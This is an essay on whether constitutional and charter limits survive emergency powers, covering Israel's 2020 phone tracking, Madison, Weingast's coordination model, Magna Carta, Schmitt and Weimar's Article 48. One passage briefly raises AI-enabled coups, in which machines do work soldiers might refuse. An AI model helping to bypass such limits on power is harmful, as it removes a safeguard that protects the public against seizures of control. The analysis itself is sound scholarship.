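# Whether Written Limits on Power Survive Emergency Powers and Seizures of Control, from Weimar to AI Governance

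## Written limits, emergency powers and the holders of powerful technology

A written limit is a rule in a constitution, statute, contract or company charter that forbids a use of power or attaches conditions to it. A constitution may forbid detention without trial, a statute may restrict whom an intelligence service can watch, and a contract may bar a buyer from using a product in certain ways. Whether such rules hold when someone powerful wants to escape them is an old question in constitutional law. It now applies to technology too, because mass surveillance and artificial intelligence (AI) give whoever controls them power over large numbers of people at once.

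A written rule may forbid a leader to do something, while another clause in the same body of law suspends that rule until a crisis is over. Often the leader also decides whether there is a crisis. The economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) report in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* that in 2017 the head of state could declare an emergency in 129 of the 159 countries with emergency clauses in their constitutions. Only 56 percent of such clauses required another body to approve the declaration.

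### Phone tracking in Israel

In March 2020, the Israeli government wanted the Israel Security Agency (ISA), the domestic intelligence service better known as the Shin Bet, to trace coronavirus infections. The agency could follow people's movements through their mobile phones far better than the police could. But an ordinary statute of 2002, the ISA Law, lists what the agency may do, which is mostly to protect the state against terrorism, subversion and espionage, and the list does not include tracing infections.

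The Knesset, Israel's parliament, was in no position to change the statute. *The Israeli Supreme Court Checks COVID-19 Electronic Surveillance* (Chachko, 2020) describes a caretaker government, a third inconclusive election within a year and a parliament that could barely act. So the government issued emergency regulations, which override existing law, under one of the Basic Laws that serve as Israel's constitution. One set let the agency track patients, and another let the police take location data from phone companies to check that people in quarantine were at home.

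A lawyer, several civil-rights groups and the journalists' union went to Israel's High Court of Justice, whose judgment in *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020) describes what followed. On 19 March the judges restricted the tracking to confirmed patients and told the government that the tracking would have to stop at noon on 24 March unless the Knesset had set up committees to oversee it by then. The Knesset formed the committees on the 24th, and the government then switched its legal basis from the emergency regulations to a clause in the ISA Law. That clause lets the government, with a Knesset committee's consent, give the agency work "in another area" to protect "essential national security interests". The committee debated the matter five times, three of them in public, and approved the decision on 31 March with an end date of 30 April.

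Under this decision, the health ministry gave the agency each patient's name, identity number and phone number. The agency sent back the patient's movements over the previous 14 days and the details of everyone who had been near the patient for more than 15 minutes. Those contacts received a text message telling them to isolate. Committee members asked how long the tracking would last. Ministry officials replied that they could not give a date and would need the tracking even more once the lockdown eased, so the easing of the emergency gave them no reason to stop.

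On 26 April the court ruled that "national security" could cover an epidemic if the danger was severe and imminent. It accepted that urgency had excused the use of so vague a clause in the first weeks, but urgency counted for less as time passed, so tracking after 30 April would need a temporary act of the Knesset. The government asked for six more weeks and began work on a bill. Chachko was uneasy about this remedy because temporary laws in Israel tend to be extended, and a statute might normalise tracking that had been exceptional under a decree. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the Supreme Court ordered an end to the programme on 1 March 2021, nearly a year after it began.

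So the limit failed within days and took most of a year to restore, even though this was a mild test. Critics worried about Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, who was under indictment and fighting for his political survival. But his government responded to both of the 2020 rulings by going to the Knesset, while leaders elsewhere have responded to courts differently.

### The terms

The Israeli case supplies examples for about half of the vocabulary.

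- A *state of emergency* is a legal condition, declared in response to a crisis, in which the executive gains powers it normally lacks and some rights or procedures stop applying. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, declared one after the failed coup of July 2016.
- An *emergency decree* is a rule with the force of law that the executive issues under emergency powers, without prior legislation. Israel's regulations of March 2020 are an example.
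- *Delegated authority* is power that a legislature has handed to the executive by statute. The "another area" clause of the ISA Law is an example, and the government needed no state of emergency to use it.
- An *enabling act* is a statute that delegates law-making power itself. The best known is Germany's of March 1933, which let Adolf Hitler's cabinet make laws that departed from the constitution.
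- A *sunset clause* ends a power on a set date unless someone renews it. The Israeli police regulations had one: the government tried to put the same powers into a statute, gave up on the bill after its first reading, and let the regulations lapse on 22 April.
- A *self-coup* is a seizure of unlawful power by a leader who already holds office lawfully, as when President Alberto Fujimori of Peru shut down his country's Congress in 1992.
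- *Autocratization* is a decline, sudden or gradual, in a country's democratic attributes. A self-coup is a fast form of it. An elected government that wears down courts and newspapers over ten years is a slow one.

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 autocratizing countries in 2025, home to 41 percent of the world's population, up from 12 countries in 2005. Its measure of legislative constraints on the executive in the United States fell by a third in 2025 alone. The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which publishes the report, draws on ratings by thousands of country experts, so these numbers reflect informed judgement rather than a count of events.

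An *enforcer* is anyone whose action makes a limit effective, such as a court, a legislature, a soldier, a civil servant, an auditor or a board. In Israel the enforcers were the court and, once it existed, the Knesset committee. Courts are often reluctant enforcers in a crisis. *Judicial deference* is their practice of accepting the executive's judgement, above all on security. Chachko notes that the Israeli court usually defers heavily on security matters, which makes its 2020 ruling more striking.

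*Entrenchment* means that a rule is harder to change than ordinary law. A bare majority can usually rewrite a statute, whereas an amendment to the United States Constitution needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. The introduction to *State of Emergency* (2024), the book by Bjørnskov and Voigt that includes their chapter on emergency constitutions, leaves statutes out of the inquiry because governments can change them quickly and are most likely to do so when an emergency arises. It concludes that a statute does not really bind a government. That seems too strong. The ISA Law was an ordinary statute, but the court still used its vagueness to send the government back to parliament, where any change would at least have to be made in the open.

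Entrenchment protects emergency clauses as well as limits on power. Countries almost never remove an emergency clause from their constitutions. Bjørnskov and Voigt find only seventeen that ever did, and most of those soon had a new one. Austria, which dropped its 1934 clause, is the only country they know of that has stayed without one.

### Why emergency clauses exist

About 90 percent of the world's constitutions contain an emergency clause. France wrote the first modern one in 1795, Spain and the new Latin American republics followed its model, and 171 countries had one by 2013. Bjørnskov and Voigt point out that absolute monarchs did not need such clauses because they had no limits to suspend. The clauses spread together with limited government. At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency in the three decades after 1985, and according to *State of Emergency*, 99 countries were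 under one at the beginning of May 2020.

The case for emergency powers starts with the need for speed, and it is much older than the modern clauses. The classic statement is a chapter of Machiavelli's *Discourses on Livy*, from the 1510s, titled *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic*. Machiavelli observes that no council or magistrate in a republic can do much alone. Each needs the agreement of others, and some dangers do not allow time to get it. A republic without a lawful fast procedure must then either keep to its rules and be ruined or break them to survive. Machiavelli worries most about what follows the second choice. Once people have the habit of breaking rules for good ends, someone will use the same excuse for bad ones. He thinks it is better to write the exception into the law beforehand, so that rules still apply during an emergency.

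His model was the Roman dictator, whom the consuls (Rome's two chief magistrates) appointed to deal with one specified danger. The dictator could decide without consulting anyone and punish without appeal. But he served for six months at most, and he could not take authority from the Senate or the people, or remake the city's institutions.

Alexander Hamilton drew a different conclusion from the same worry. In *The Federalist 23*, a newspaper essay he wrote under the pen name Publius in December 1787, he argues that nobody can foresee what dangers a nation will face or what means it will need against them, so "no constitutional shackles can wisely be imposed" on the power to raise and direct armed forces. Machiavelli wanted a special power with strict limits, whereas Hamilton wanted the ordinary government to hold this power at all times. He looked for safety in the structure of that government.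 If the people cannot trust the structure, he argues, they should reject it rather than accept it and deny it the necessary powers. Anyone who drafts an emergency clause still has to choose between listing the powers, which may omit the one that the next crisis demands, and granting whatever is necessary.

Both arguments have merit, and the Israeli case shows why speed matters, because the virus was spreading in March and the Knesset had no working committees. But the need for speed justifies the first weeks of an emergency power much better than it justifies the tenth month, which was the court's point about urgency.

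Machiavelli's other argument, that a lawful exception prevents unlawful ones, holds only for leaders who would break the rules if there were no emergency clause but would stay within the clause if there were one. Some leaders fit that description, but Rafael Trujillo did not. *State of Emergency* recounts how he used a hurricane that struck shortly after he became president of the Dominican Republic in 1930 to seize bank accounts, levy emergency taxes and impose martial law, which helped secure a personal rule that lasted for decades. Erdoğan's 2016 emergency also reached well beyond the coup plotters. He detained thousands of people without trial, dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and obtained a new constitutional text that gave the president more power.

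Machiavelli credits the good record of the Roman dictators to the combination of a short term, narrow authority and an uncorrupted people. He blames the later tyranny on citizens who held command for too long. If the title of dictator had not existed, he says, they would have taken another, since people with power easily find a name for it. If he is right, the wording of any written limit matters mainly while nobody is strong enough to ignore it.

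### Two senses of durability

When people say that a rule has lasted, they may mean that nobody has repealed it and it remains in the constitution. Or they may mean that it still stops officials from doing things they would otherwise do.

A law's wording can survive even when the law fails to restrain the government. In March 2020, the government put the agency to work tracking patients without changing a word of the ISA Law. The law failed to restrain the government at first, but did so partly once a court relied on it to set a date by which the government had to get new authority or stop. *State of Emergency* treats the gap between constitutional text and constitutional reality as something to measure, and lists three ways a government can violate the constitution's emergency provisions: declaring an emergency without following the procedure, using powers the clause does not grant, or continuing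 the emergency past the maximum term.

A constitution's text is a poor guide to how much power a government will really have. Bjørnskov and Voigt scored the emergency powers in several hundred constitutions from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.31 for both democracies and autocracies. They suggest that autocrats may be able to overstep the text without political consequences, or that drafters everywhere may now copy a common standard. In either case, the text alone does not show which governments keep to it.

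The second sense is the one that matters to a person in a cell or under surveillance, but it is much harder to observe. A rule that everyone obeys may have no effect, because nobody wants to do what it forbids. Its effect is hard to judge until someone with power wants to break it.

### Two kinds of technology holder

A technology holder is a government, agency, company or person that controls a technology that gives power over others. The limits on a holder depend a good deal on which of these it is.

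A state may use a technology on its own population, as Israel did with phone data. The limits on such use are mostly public law, including constitutions, surveillance statutes and court rulings. Legislatures make these rules in public, and in many countries citizens can go to court over a breach.

A company, or the person who runs it, may instead control a technology that the state depends on. In a small example from the Israeli case, the health ministry looked at what private firms could offer before it turned to the security agency, and found it inadequate. It also approached large international companies whose technology might have helped, but got no positive reply, according to the government's submissions in *Ben Meir*. The government could assign a task to its own agency by a decision and a committee vote, but it could only ask these companies for help.

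Limits on holders of this second kind are mostly charters, contracts and regulation. A charter sets out who appoints and removes the directors, a contract sets out what each side may do with the product, and regulation adds duties from outside. Charters and contracts are private instruments, and the parties to a contract can usually rewrite it between themselves, without public debate and without consulting the people the technology affects. A company's terms can also restrict a government customer by forbidding certain uses, but the government makes the law and has emergency powers that it may be able to use against the company.

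Some technologies will have both private and government holders. The most capable AI systems come from private companies, and governments want them for intelligence and defence. AI also makes it more important that written limits on power survive, because in an AI-enabled coup machines would do work that soldiers and officials might refuse to do.

### Four routes round a limit

A leader can get past a written limit without openly repealing it in four main ways. One is decree, in which the leader declares an emergency and issues rules that override the law. Another is delegation, in which the leader finds or obtains a statute that grants the power. Israel's government used decree first and then, within a couple of weeks, delegation.

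Secret reinterpretation changes what officials take a rule to mean without changing its text. The broad reading of "national security" in *Ben Meir* was also a reinterpretation, but the government had to argue for it in a public judgment that anyone could attack. When government lawyers reinterpret a rule in a classified memorandum, the people the rule protects do not know that its meaning has changed and have nothing to challenge in court.

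The remaining way around written limits is to disable their enforcers by packing a court, dismissing an inspector or sending the legislature home. Israel's Knesset was weak in March 2020 because of deadlocked elections, but a leader can often keep a parliament from sitting deliberately. As of 2017, by Bjørnskov and Voigt's count, only 15 percent of constitutional emergency provisions expressly forbade dissolving the legislature during the emergency.

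## Why a written rule can bind people who control force

The people a constitution restrains usually command the soldiers and police who would have to enforce it. In *Federalist No. 48*, a February 1788 essay defending the proposed United States Constitution, James Madison asked whether it was enough to mark the limits of each branch of government on paper and trust to "these parchment barriers against the encroaching spirit of power". Most of the American states had relied on written limits alone, and he thought this had gone badly.

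Pennsylvania had a Council of Censors to check whether officials obeyed the state constitution. When the council met in 1783 and 1784, it found that the legislature had passed a great many laws without first printing the bills for the public, had violated the right to trial by jury, and had changed judicial salaries fixed by the constitution. Virginia's constitution declared the three branches separate, but judges and executive officers depended on the legislature for their pay, and some for their jobs, so they were badly placed to object when the legislature took over their work.

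Madison feared legislatures most, and thought people would immediately notice an executive or court trying to usurp power. He seems to have misjudged which branch was the greatest threat, since the later history of emergency powers is mostly about executives. But the weakness he saw in written rules is the same whoever breaks them.

He proposed a remedy a few days later in *The Federalist 51*. Each branch's officials should have both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others, or in his words, "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He wanted each branch to have as little say as possible in choosing the other branches' members or setting their pay. He also wanted to divide the legislature, because it was the strongest branch, into two chambers elected in different ways. The states and the federal government would watch each other, and the country was so large and would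 have so many competing interests that it would be hard to assemble a majority bent on oppression.

Madison did not expect even this to hold in a crisis. In a letter to Thomas Jefferson of 17 October 1788, he wrote that if a rebellion alarmed the public as well as the government, and they suspended habeas corpus (a prisoner's right to have a judge review the detention), "no written prohibitions on earth would prevent the measure". He worried, as Machiavelli had about Rome, that a rule people repeatedly break in extraordinary cases stops working in ordinary ones too, so he advised against absolute restrictions that emergencies might overrule.

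In the same letter, Madison did see some uses for written rules. Under a monarchy, he wrote, the nation is stronger than the king if it acts together, and a charter can be "a signal for rousing & uniting the superior force of the community". In a republic, the majority already holds the force, so nobody stronger exists to protect a minority from it. Even there, he thought a bill of rights could help in two ways. The nation might gradually come to believe in its principles, which would then counteract interest and passion. And if the rulers turned against the majority, people could rally round it, an idea that already contains much of the modern theory.

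### Levinson's puzzle

In *Parchment and Politics*, the legal scholar Daryl Levinson (2011) asks what keeps Madison's constitutional protections in place. Lawyers usually answer that courts enforce the constitution, but courts are institutions too, and Levinson, borrowing a phrase from another scholar, asks why people with money and guns would submit to "people armed only with gavels". The separation of powers has the same difficulty, because a majority strong enough to ignore a right may also be strong enough to ignore the rule that there are two legislative chambers.

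Levinson argues that Madison's design needs two things that Madison did not explain. First, officials must want to defend their branch. But a senator's career depends on getting things done for voters, and helping a president with the same aims may do more for that career than guarding the Senate's powers. Second, the structure must stay in place when it becomes inconvenient. In 1801 the outgoing Federalist Party, which had just lost the elections to Jefferson's Republicans, tried to keep some power through the courts. Once in office, the Republicans repealed the Judiciary Act of 1801, began impeaching Federalist judges and intimidated the Supreme Court into submission.

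In a passage of *Leviathan* (1651) that Levinson quotes, Thomas Hobbes takes the sceptical view that someone who can repeal a law at will is not bound by it. Adding another enforcer does not help by itself, since somebody must then protect that enforcer.

Yet some limits hold. Levinson observes that popular American presidents do not normally rule by decree or run for third terms, and that dominant parties usually do not interfere with elections. He also reports that written constitutions since 1789 have lasted nineteen years on average, so a good theory has to explain both why some limits hold and why others fail.

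He finds the most promising explanations in the social sciences. People who disagree about policy may still prefer a settled procedure to repeated fights over procedure. Parties that expect to lose an election some day have reason to support an independent court that can constrain their opponents. People also build careers and organisations around existing rules, so they stand to lose if the rules change. When the Supreme Court required legislative districts of equal population in the 1960s, sitting politicians attacked the decision fiercely. Once legislators had won seats in the new districts, they had strong reason to defend it.

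### Resistance as a coordination problem

Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) treats protecting citizens' rights from the ruler as a coordination problem among the citizens. A ruler can usually defeat any one group that resists him, but perhaps not several at once, so each group's decision whether to resist depends on what it expects the others to do.

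A *self-enforcing rule* is one that the people able to break it choose to keep, because breaking it would leave them worse off. In *Constitutional Stability and the Deferential Court*, which PolicyEd's *Credible Commitments* summarises, Sonia Mittal and Weingast argue that a democratic constitution survives only if those with the power to disrupt democracy prefer not to. The median democracy lasts sixteen years, by the figures Mittal and Weingast cite, so few constitutions seem to meet this condition for long.

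In this example, whose numbers are illustrative and not Weingast's, a ruler is about to break a written limit. If he succeeds, each of two groups loses 3. A group loses 1 by resisting, whatever happens, and the groups stop him only if both resist. Each group's total loss therefore depends on both groups' choices.

| | The other group resists | The other group stays quiet |
|---|---|---|
| This group resists | 1 | 4 |
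| This group stays quiet | 3 | 3 |

Let *p* be this group's estimate of the chance that the other will resist. Staying quiet loses the group 3 for certain. Resisting loses it 1 if the other group resists too and 4 if it doesn't, an average of 4 − 3*p*. The group resists when this average is less than 3, which is when *p* is above 1/3.

Two outcomes are stable. If both groups expect resistance, both resist, and the ruler is better off not trying. If neither expects it, neither resists, and each loses 3 when it could have lost 1. The groups have the same grievances in both outcomes but different expectations.

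A clear written limit can give each group more reason to expect that the other will resist a violation, though it adds no force to either side. Suppose the limit is vague, and each group sees a 50 percent chance that the other will recognise a violation and a 60 percent chance that it will resist if it does. The chance that the other group will resist is then 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, and neither group acts. If the text is clear and everyone has read it, each group can expect the other to recognise the violation, and the chance rises to 0.6.

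More generally, the threshold is the cost of resisting divided by the loss from the violation. A ruler who doubles the cost of resisting to 2, say by jailing protesters, raises the threshold to 2/3. He can also raise it by taking less at a time. If each group loses only 1.25 from a violation and the cost of resisting is still 1, a group must be 80 percent sure that others will join before it resists. This may be part of the reason slow autocratization is so hard to stop, since each step is barely worth resisting.

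The ruler does even better by harming one group and sparing the other. The spared group loses nothing if he succeeds and loses 1 if it resists, so it stays out. The victim knows this and gives in too, because it would lose 4 by resisting alone instead of 3. Weingast describes such asymmetries in his abstract as difficult for citizens to resolve when nobody organises them.

The spared group might still join the victims if it looks ahead. Suppose it is sure that the victims will fight, and thinks that a ruler who succeeds this time may target it later, at the same loss of 3. Joining is then worthwhile if the group thinks its chance of being next is above 1/3. So a general rule, such as one against detention without trial, protects an unpopular minority only if other people think the same could happen to them.

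In 1201 King John of England confirmed a charter that gave the country's small Jewish community the right to hold land and move freely. In 1290 Edward I broke the charter and expelled the Jews. He had no reason to fear that the barons would revolt over this, because they had asked for the expulsion in return for agreeing to a new tax.

### Magna Carta

*An economic analysis of Magna Carta* (Leeson and Suarez, 2016) uses the theory of self-enforcing charters to explain why Magna Carta failed in 1215 but later held. Drawing on work by Mittal, Weingast and others, the paper sets out three conditions a charter must meet to enforce itself. The charter's limits must be clear and public, both the ruler and the subjects must gain from the bargain, and the charter must serve every group whose help a successful rebellion would need.

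The charter of 1215 did well on the last of these. John's barons wrote it after a revolt over taxes and seized property, but they included promises to the Church, the knights, the towns and free men generally. Leeson and Suarez attribute these promises to calculation rather than generosity, since the barons might need these people again.

But some of the most important promises were unclear. The king agreed to abolish "evil customs" in the royal forests and to return property he had taken "unjustly", but the charter didn't list the customs or define what was unjust. Few copies reached the counties, so most people had little idea what it contained. The charter also gave John very little, and he had agreed to it because the rebels held London. Chapter 61 let the barons choose 25 of their own to form a court that could seize the king's property if he broke his word. John preferred another war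 to living under this court, and the two sides were fighting again within about three months.

John died in 1216, and the regents for his nine-year-old son, Henry III, reissued the charter without the court of barons or the clauses on returning property. In 1217 a separate Charter of the Forest replaced the vague promise about evil customs with detailed rules. The regents ordered county courts to have the text read out in full. In 1225 Henry needed money for an army to defend his lands in France, and the barons agreed to pay if he reissued both charters under his own seal.

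The most striking change in the reissues is the removal of chapter 61, which had given the charter a powerful enforcer. The removal made the charter weaker on paper, but an enforcement clause may do more harm than good if the ruler would rather fight than accept it.

The story supports the theory, but it is one case. The terms fit the outcomes well, but Leeson and Suarez knew the outcomes when they judged which clauses were clear enough and which bargains were good enough. Several things also changed at once, including the king, so something else could explain why the charter lasted. One possibility is that a nobleman, William Marshal, was governing for the young Henry, but Leeson and Suarez point out that Marshal's reissues removed the clauses that most favoured the nobles. The charter also held only in a loose sense. Several later kings reconfirmed it, which suggests that their subjects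 did not take it for granted, and Henry himself faced a barons' war in the 1260s.

### Stopping a violation in progress

Bandeira (2024), in *Constitutions as Credible Constraints on Despots*, argues that the threat of rebellion comes into play too late, after the ruler has already acted. His model is a game between a leader, a citizen and a legislature. The leader announces a tax rate, the citizen decides how much to produce, and the leader is then tempted to raise the rate, because the goods already exist. Bandeira assumes that citizens can coordinate and will always punish a leader who cheats, but he finds that this punishment is not enough to restrain a powerful leader.

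In his model, somebody inside the government must have a reason to oppose the leader before the violation succeeds. Legislators can take a bribe to approve the new tax, or they can vote against it, risk repression and perhaps replace the leader. The constitution has to make it difficult for the leader to bribe or repress enough of them. If a legislature of 100 must be unanimous, the leader has to bribe all 100 members, but a single dissenter can block him and is easy to remove. If one vote were enough to pass the tax, he would have to repress everyone but bribe only one member. Under majority rule, he must bribe 51 or repress 50.

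Voting must also be open in this model so that the public knows whom to spare when it punishes the leader's allies. This is close to Madison's idea that ambition should counteract ambition, but it adds a motive he left out, which is that legislators who resist may get the leader's job.

Bandeira's own example of failure is Sudan. In 2019 the army deposed the dictator Omar al-Bashir and signed a constitutional charter to share power with civilians. In 2021 it took full control in another coup. General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, who led the army and its side of the agreement, evidently had less to fear from breaking the charter than its civilian signatories had hoped.

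### Schmitt and the power to declare an exception

All these accounts assume that people can tell when a ruler has broken the rules. The German jurist Carl Schmitt thought this assumption fails in an emergency. He opened *Political Theology* (1922) by defining the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception.

His argument starts from the premise that legal rules depend on a normal situation. A rule about elections or arrests makes sense only while there is enough order to apply it. No drafter can describe in advance every danger or what dealing with it will require, so somebody must judge whether the situation is still normal. If that person's judgement is final, he can suspend the other rules, and the real power lies with him whatever the constitution says. Giving the decision to a court or a parliament only makes that body the sovereign.

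This is a serious argument that describes many constitutions rather well, and Hamilton had already accepted its premise about unforeseeable dangers. Where the head of state can declare an emergency, Schmitt's sovereign seems easy to identify. Schmitt's own career suggests where the argument can lead, since he joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and defended its rule in writing.

But Schmitt treats several decisions as one. A constitution can let one person declare an emergency, another use the emergency powers, and a third decide whether to prolong the emergency. Rome's consuls appointed someone else as dictator. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed that each extension of an emergency require a larger majority than the last. Schmitt could answer that someone must still make the final decision if these people disagree.

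Whether anyone has the last word depends on who obeys. A declaration of emergency is an order to soldiers and officials, and each of them must guess what the others will do, like the two groups in the example. South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, and the legislature voted it down within hours. Defining the sovereign as whoever wins would save Schmitt's thesis, since the legislature would count as sovereign. But under that definition the thesis can never be wrong, and it doesn't help predict who will win.

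In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), the legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus argues that a government which claims its emergency powers from law also takes on what law requires, such as giving reasons, following a fair procedure and accepting review. If ordinary courts are too slow or cannot see secret evidence, parliament can design better-suited bodies instead of exempting the government from law.

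Dyzenhaus distinguishes "black holes", where officials act with no legal control, from "grey holes", where some procedure exists but is too weak to restrain anyone. He thinks grey holes are worse because the government gets credit for acting lawfully while doing as it likes. He hopes that a government that wants legal cover will have to argue its case before someone who may reject it. The Israeli government did so over phone tracking in 2020 and was given a deadline.

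This shows that emergency law need not be empty, but it does not show that judges will insist on real reasons when they are frightened or the government is popular. In *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (2009), Adrian Vermeule argued that grey holes are unavoidable in practice, because legislatures cannot write precise rules for every crisis and judges will not hold officials to strict ones. Dyzenhaus's argument also does not apply to a government that no longer cares whether its actions look legal.

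### Posner and Vermeule on law and politics

Vermeule and Eric Posner, both American law professors, make a broader case against Madison in *The Executive Unbound* (2011). They argue that Congress lacks the information and speed to manage a modern crisis, so it hands broad powers to the president, while courts get involved late and mostly defer. They conclude that the separation of powers has largely stopped working as a restraint, and that laws meant to restore it do little.

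Posner and Vermeule think that politics still restrains the president. He has to win elections, keep public support, and convince people that a crisis is real. A president whom people distrust may even limit himself to gain credibility, for instance by giving important posts to members of the other party. Posner and Vermeule think that these restraints work fairly well in a rich, educated democracy, and that Americans worry too much about tyranny.

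The first half of this argument is strong. If Congress and the courts give way when the president is popular and stop doing so when he is not, then popularity explains the outcome and law explains very little. The recent fall in V-Dem's measure of legislative constraints on the American executive is consistent with their account of Congress. Their reassurance about politics is harder to accept without more evidence, because a president who escapes legal limits may also be able to weaken the elections and the press that political limits depend on.

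Levinson agrees with them that a constitution is only parchment without political support. They disagree over whether the text affects that support. On the coordination view it does, because the public needs a shared idea of what counts as going too far. People may dislike a president for many reasons without all acting on the same day, but nobody disputes the date his term ends, so they can coordinate around it.

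Posner and Vermeule could fairly reply that presidents may obey precise rules mostly because they have little reason to break them. Levinson himself notes that the American constitution is most precise where the stakes are low and people care more about having a rule than about its content. He counts the end dates of terms among these rules, though the stakes would be high for a president who wanted to stay in office. The useful cases are those in which a leader badly wants to break a precise rule.

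### What each theory predicts

| Theory | A written limit should hold when | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Madison's rival branches | Officials gain personally by defending their own branch | Legislators and judges with secure posts and a motive to resist hand over their power anyway |
| Coordination | A breach is obvious, harms several strong groups, and each expects the others to resist | A vague limit holds even though breaking it would harm only one weak group |
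| Schmitt | The person who can declare an emergency chooses to respect it | That person declares an emergency and others end it by lawful means against his will |
| Posner and Vermeule | Breaking it would cost the leader public support | A popular leader gives way to a law that most people would let him break |
| Dyzenhaus | The government wants legal cover and judges demand real reasons | Judges demand reasons, and a government that wants legal cover ignores them at little cost |

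The coordination theory is the hardest of these to refute by pointing to a limit that failed. Under this theory, a limit can collapse even when every condition looks favourable, because two groups that would both gain from resisting may still both stay quiet. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a limit to survive, so limits that survive without them are a better test of the theory.

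The outcome of a crisis often fits more than one theory. If an unpopular president declares an emergency and has to withdraw it, Posner and Vermeule can attribute the withdrawal to his unpopularity, and Weingast can attribute it to the clarity of the rule he broke. Choosing between these explanations requires evidence from the hours or weeks before the outcome was certain. That evidence includes whether soldiers and officials asked if their orders were lawful, whether they waited to see what others did, and whether people who supported the leader's aims refused to go along with his methods.

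## Rule by emergency decree in Weimar Germany

Germany adopted a republican constitution in August 1919, nine months after the monarchy fell. The republic is named after Weimar, the town where an assembly wrote the constitution. Voters elected a parliament, the Reichstag, and a president who served for seven years. The chancellor and his ministers needed the Reichstag's confidence, but the president appointed and dismissed them. The president also had emergency powers under Article 48. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. His government used these powers to jail opponents and take over the federal states, and within two months the Reichstag had voted to let his cabinet make laws without its approval.

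### Article 48, clause by clause

The first of Article 48's five paragraphs let the president use the army against any federal state that failed in its duties under the constitution or national law.

The second contained the general emergency power. When public order and security were "seriously disturbed or endangered", the president could take "the measures necessary for their restoration" (translation from German History in Documents and Images, *The Weimar Constitution (August 11, 1919)*). He could temporarily suspend seven articles of the constitution, which protected personal liberty, the home, the privacy of letters and telephone calls, free expression, assembly, association and property. Suspending the article on personal liberty made an arrest harder to contest, because that article required the authorities to tell prisoners by the next day who had ordered their detention and why.

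Under the third paragraph of Article 48, the president had to inform the Reichstag of his measures without delay, and the Reichstag could annul them by a simple majority. The fourth paragraph gave state governments a similar power in urgent cases, until the president or the Reichstag told them to stop.

The fifth paragraph of Article 48 left the details to a later statute. The Reichstag adopted a resolution on the subject during the 1930 budget debates, according to the index of its proceedings, Reichstagsprotokolle's *Ausnahmezustand*, but it never passed the statute. So no law fixed how long an emergency could last or what counted as a measure. The article did not mention law-making, but governments read "measures" to include decrees with the force of statute.

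Each decree also needed the signature of the chancellor or a minister. The president could therefore be stopped only by the Reichstag or by a chancellor he could dismiss.

### July 1930 and the right of repeal

Under Article 25 the president could dissolve the Reichstag, though only once for the same reason, and an election had to follow within 60 days. In July 1930 this power came into conflict with the Reichstag's right to repeal emergency decrees. The Reichstag voted down Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's plan to cover the budget deficit. On 16 July President Paul von Hindenburg put the measures into force by decree, the first time a president had done this with a bill that the Reichstag had rejected.

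On 18 July the Reichstag voted by 236 to 221 to annul the decrees. Hindenburg withdrew them, as the constitution required, and dissolved the Reichstag the same day. On 26 July, with no parliament to object, he issued a new decree that contained essentially the same measures and the budget. Lawyers had reason to doubt that a clause on public order covered taxes. Archivportal-D's list of the Reich Chancellery's files for that month includes a legal opinion by Carl Schmitt on whether the president could replace finance statutes with decrees, and another by the constitutional lawyer Richard Thoma.

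The September 1930 election raised the Nazis from 12 seats to 107. When Brüning's opponents next moved to repeal his decrees, they lost by 292 votes to 254, according to Reichstagsprotokolle. The Social Democrats had voted for repeal in July but now tolerated Brüning, largely because they feared what might replace him. In September 1932 Hindenburg went further and dissolved a new Reichstag before it could vote, citing the danger that it would demand the repeal of a decree.

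The Reichstag kept its constitutional right to repeal emergency decrees throughout. But deputies who used it could expect to lose their seats immediately and see the same decree reissued before a new Reichstag met.

### From Ebert to the presidential cabinets

Friedrich Ebert, the first president and a Social Democrat, also used Article 48 heavily. *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933* (Morsey 2010), a collection of documents on the Enabling Act, counts 136 emergency decrees between 1919 and 1923, as well as six enabling acts. Germany faced attempted coups, uprisings and hyperinflation in those years. In October 1923 Ebert sent troops into Saxony and Thuringia to remove Communists from the state governments. He also used the article for economic policy, but generally acted with the agreement of the cabinet and parliament.

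Hindenburg issued fewer decrees than Ebert, about 109 from 1930 to 1932, but under Hindenburg decrees took the place of ordinary legislation.

| Year | Days the Reichstag sat | Statutes it passed | Emergency decrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 94 | 98 | 5 |
| 1931 | 41 | 34 | 44 |
| 1932 | 13 | 5 | 60 |

The legal scholar Schneider (1953), in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*, gives the same numbers of statutes but counts 42 decrees in 1931. He adds that many of the decrees authorised the cabinet to issue further rules, some of which could change the decree itself.

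Historians call the governments of these years presidential cabinets. From April 1930, according to *Die Staatsnotstandsplanung unter Papen und Schleicher*, the chancellor depended entirely on the president's confidence. The chancellor's signature on a decree was therefore a weak check on the president who had chosen him.

### The takeover of Prussia

Prussia held about three fifths of Germany's population and had the country's largest police force. Its government, under the Social Democrat Otto Braun, had lost its majority in the election of April 1932 and stayed on as a caretaker. On 20 July Hindenburg used Article 48 to hand control of Prussia to Franz von Papen, who had succeeded Brüning as chancellor. Papen argued that Braun's ministers could not keep order, after street fighting between Nazis, Communists and police had killed eighteen people in Altona three days earlier. Braun's ministers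 went to court rather than call out the police or the trade unions.

On 25 October the constitutional court (the Staatsgerichtshof) found that Prussia had not failed in its duties, so the first paragraph of Article 48 did not apply. But it accepted that the second paragraph let Papen run the Prussian administration temporarily. Braun's ministers kept their offices in name and the right to cast Prussia's votes in the Reichsrat, the chamber that represented the states in national legislation.

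Papen thus kept the police, and the other half of the ruling did not last long. Braun's delegates still sat in the Reichsrat when Hitler first visited it as chancellor on 2 February 1933, and he demanded a change. Four days later, Schneider reports, Hindenburg signed a decree that gave the Braun government's remaining powers to Papen as well. The deposed ministers sued again, but they resigned in March and nobody pursued the case.

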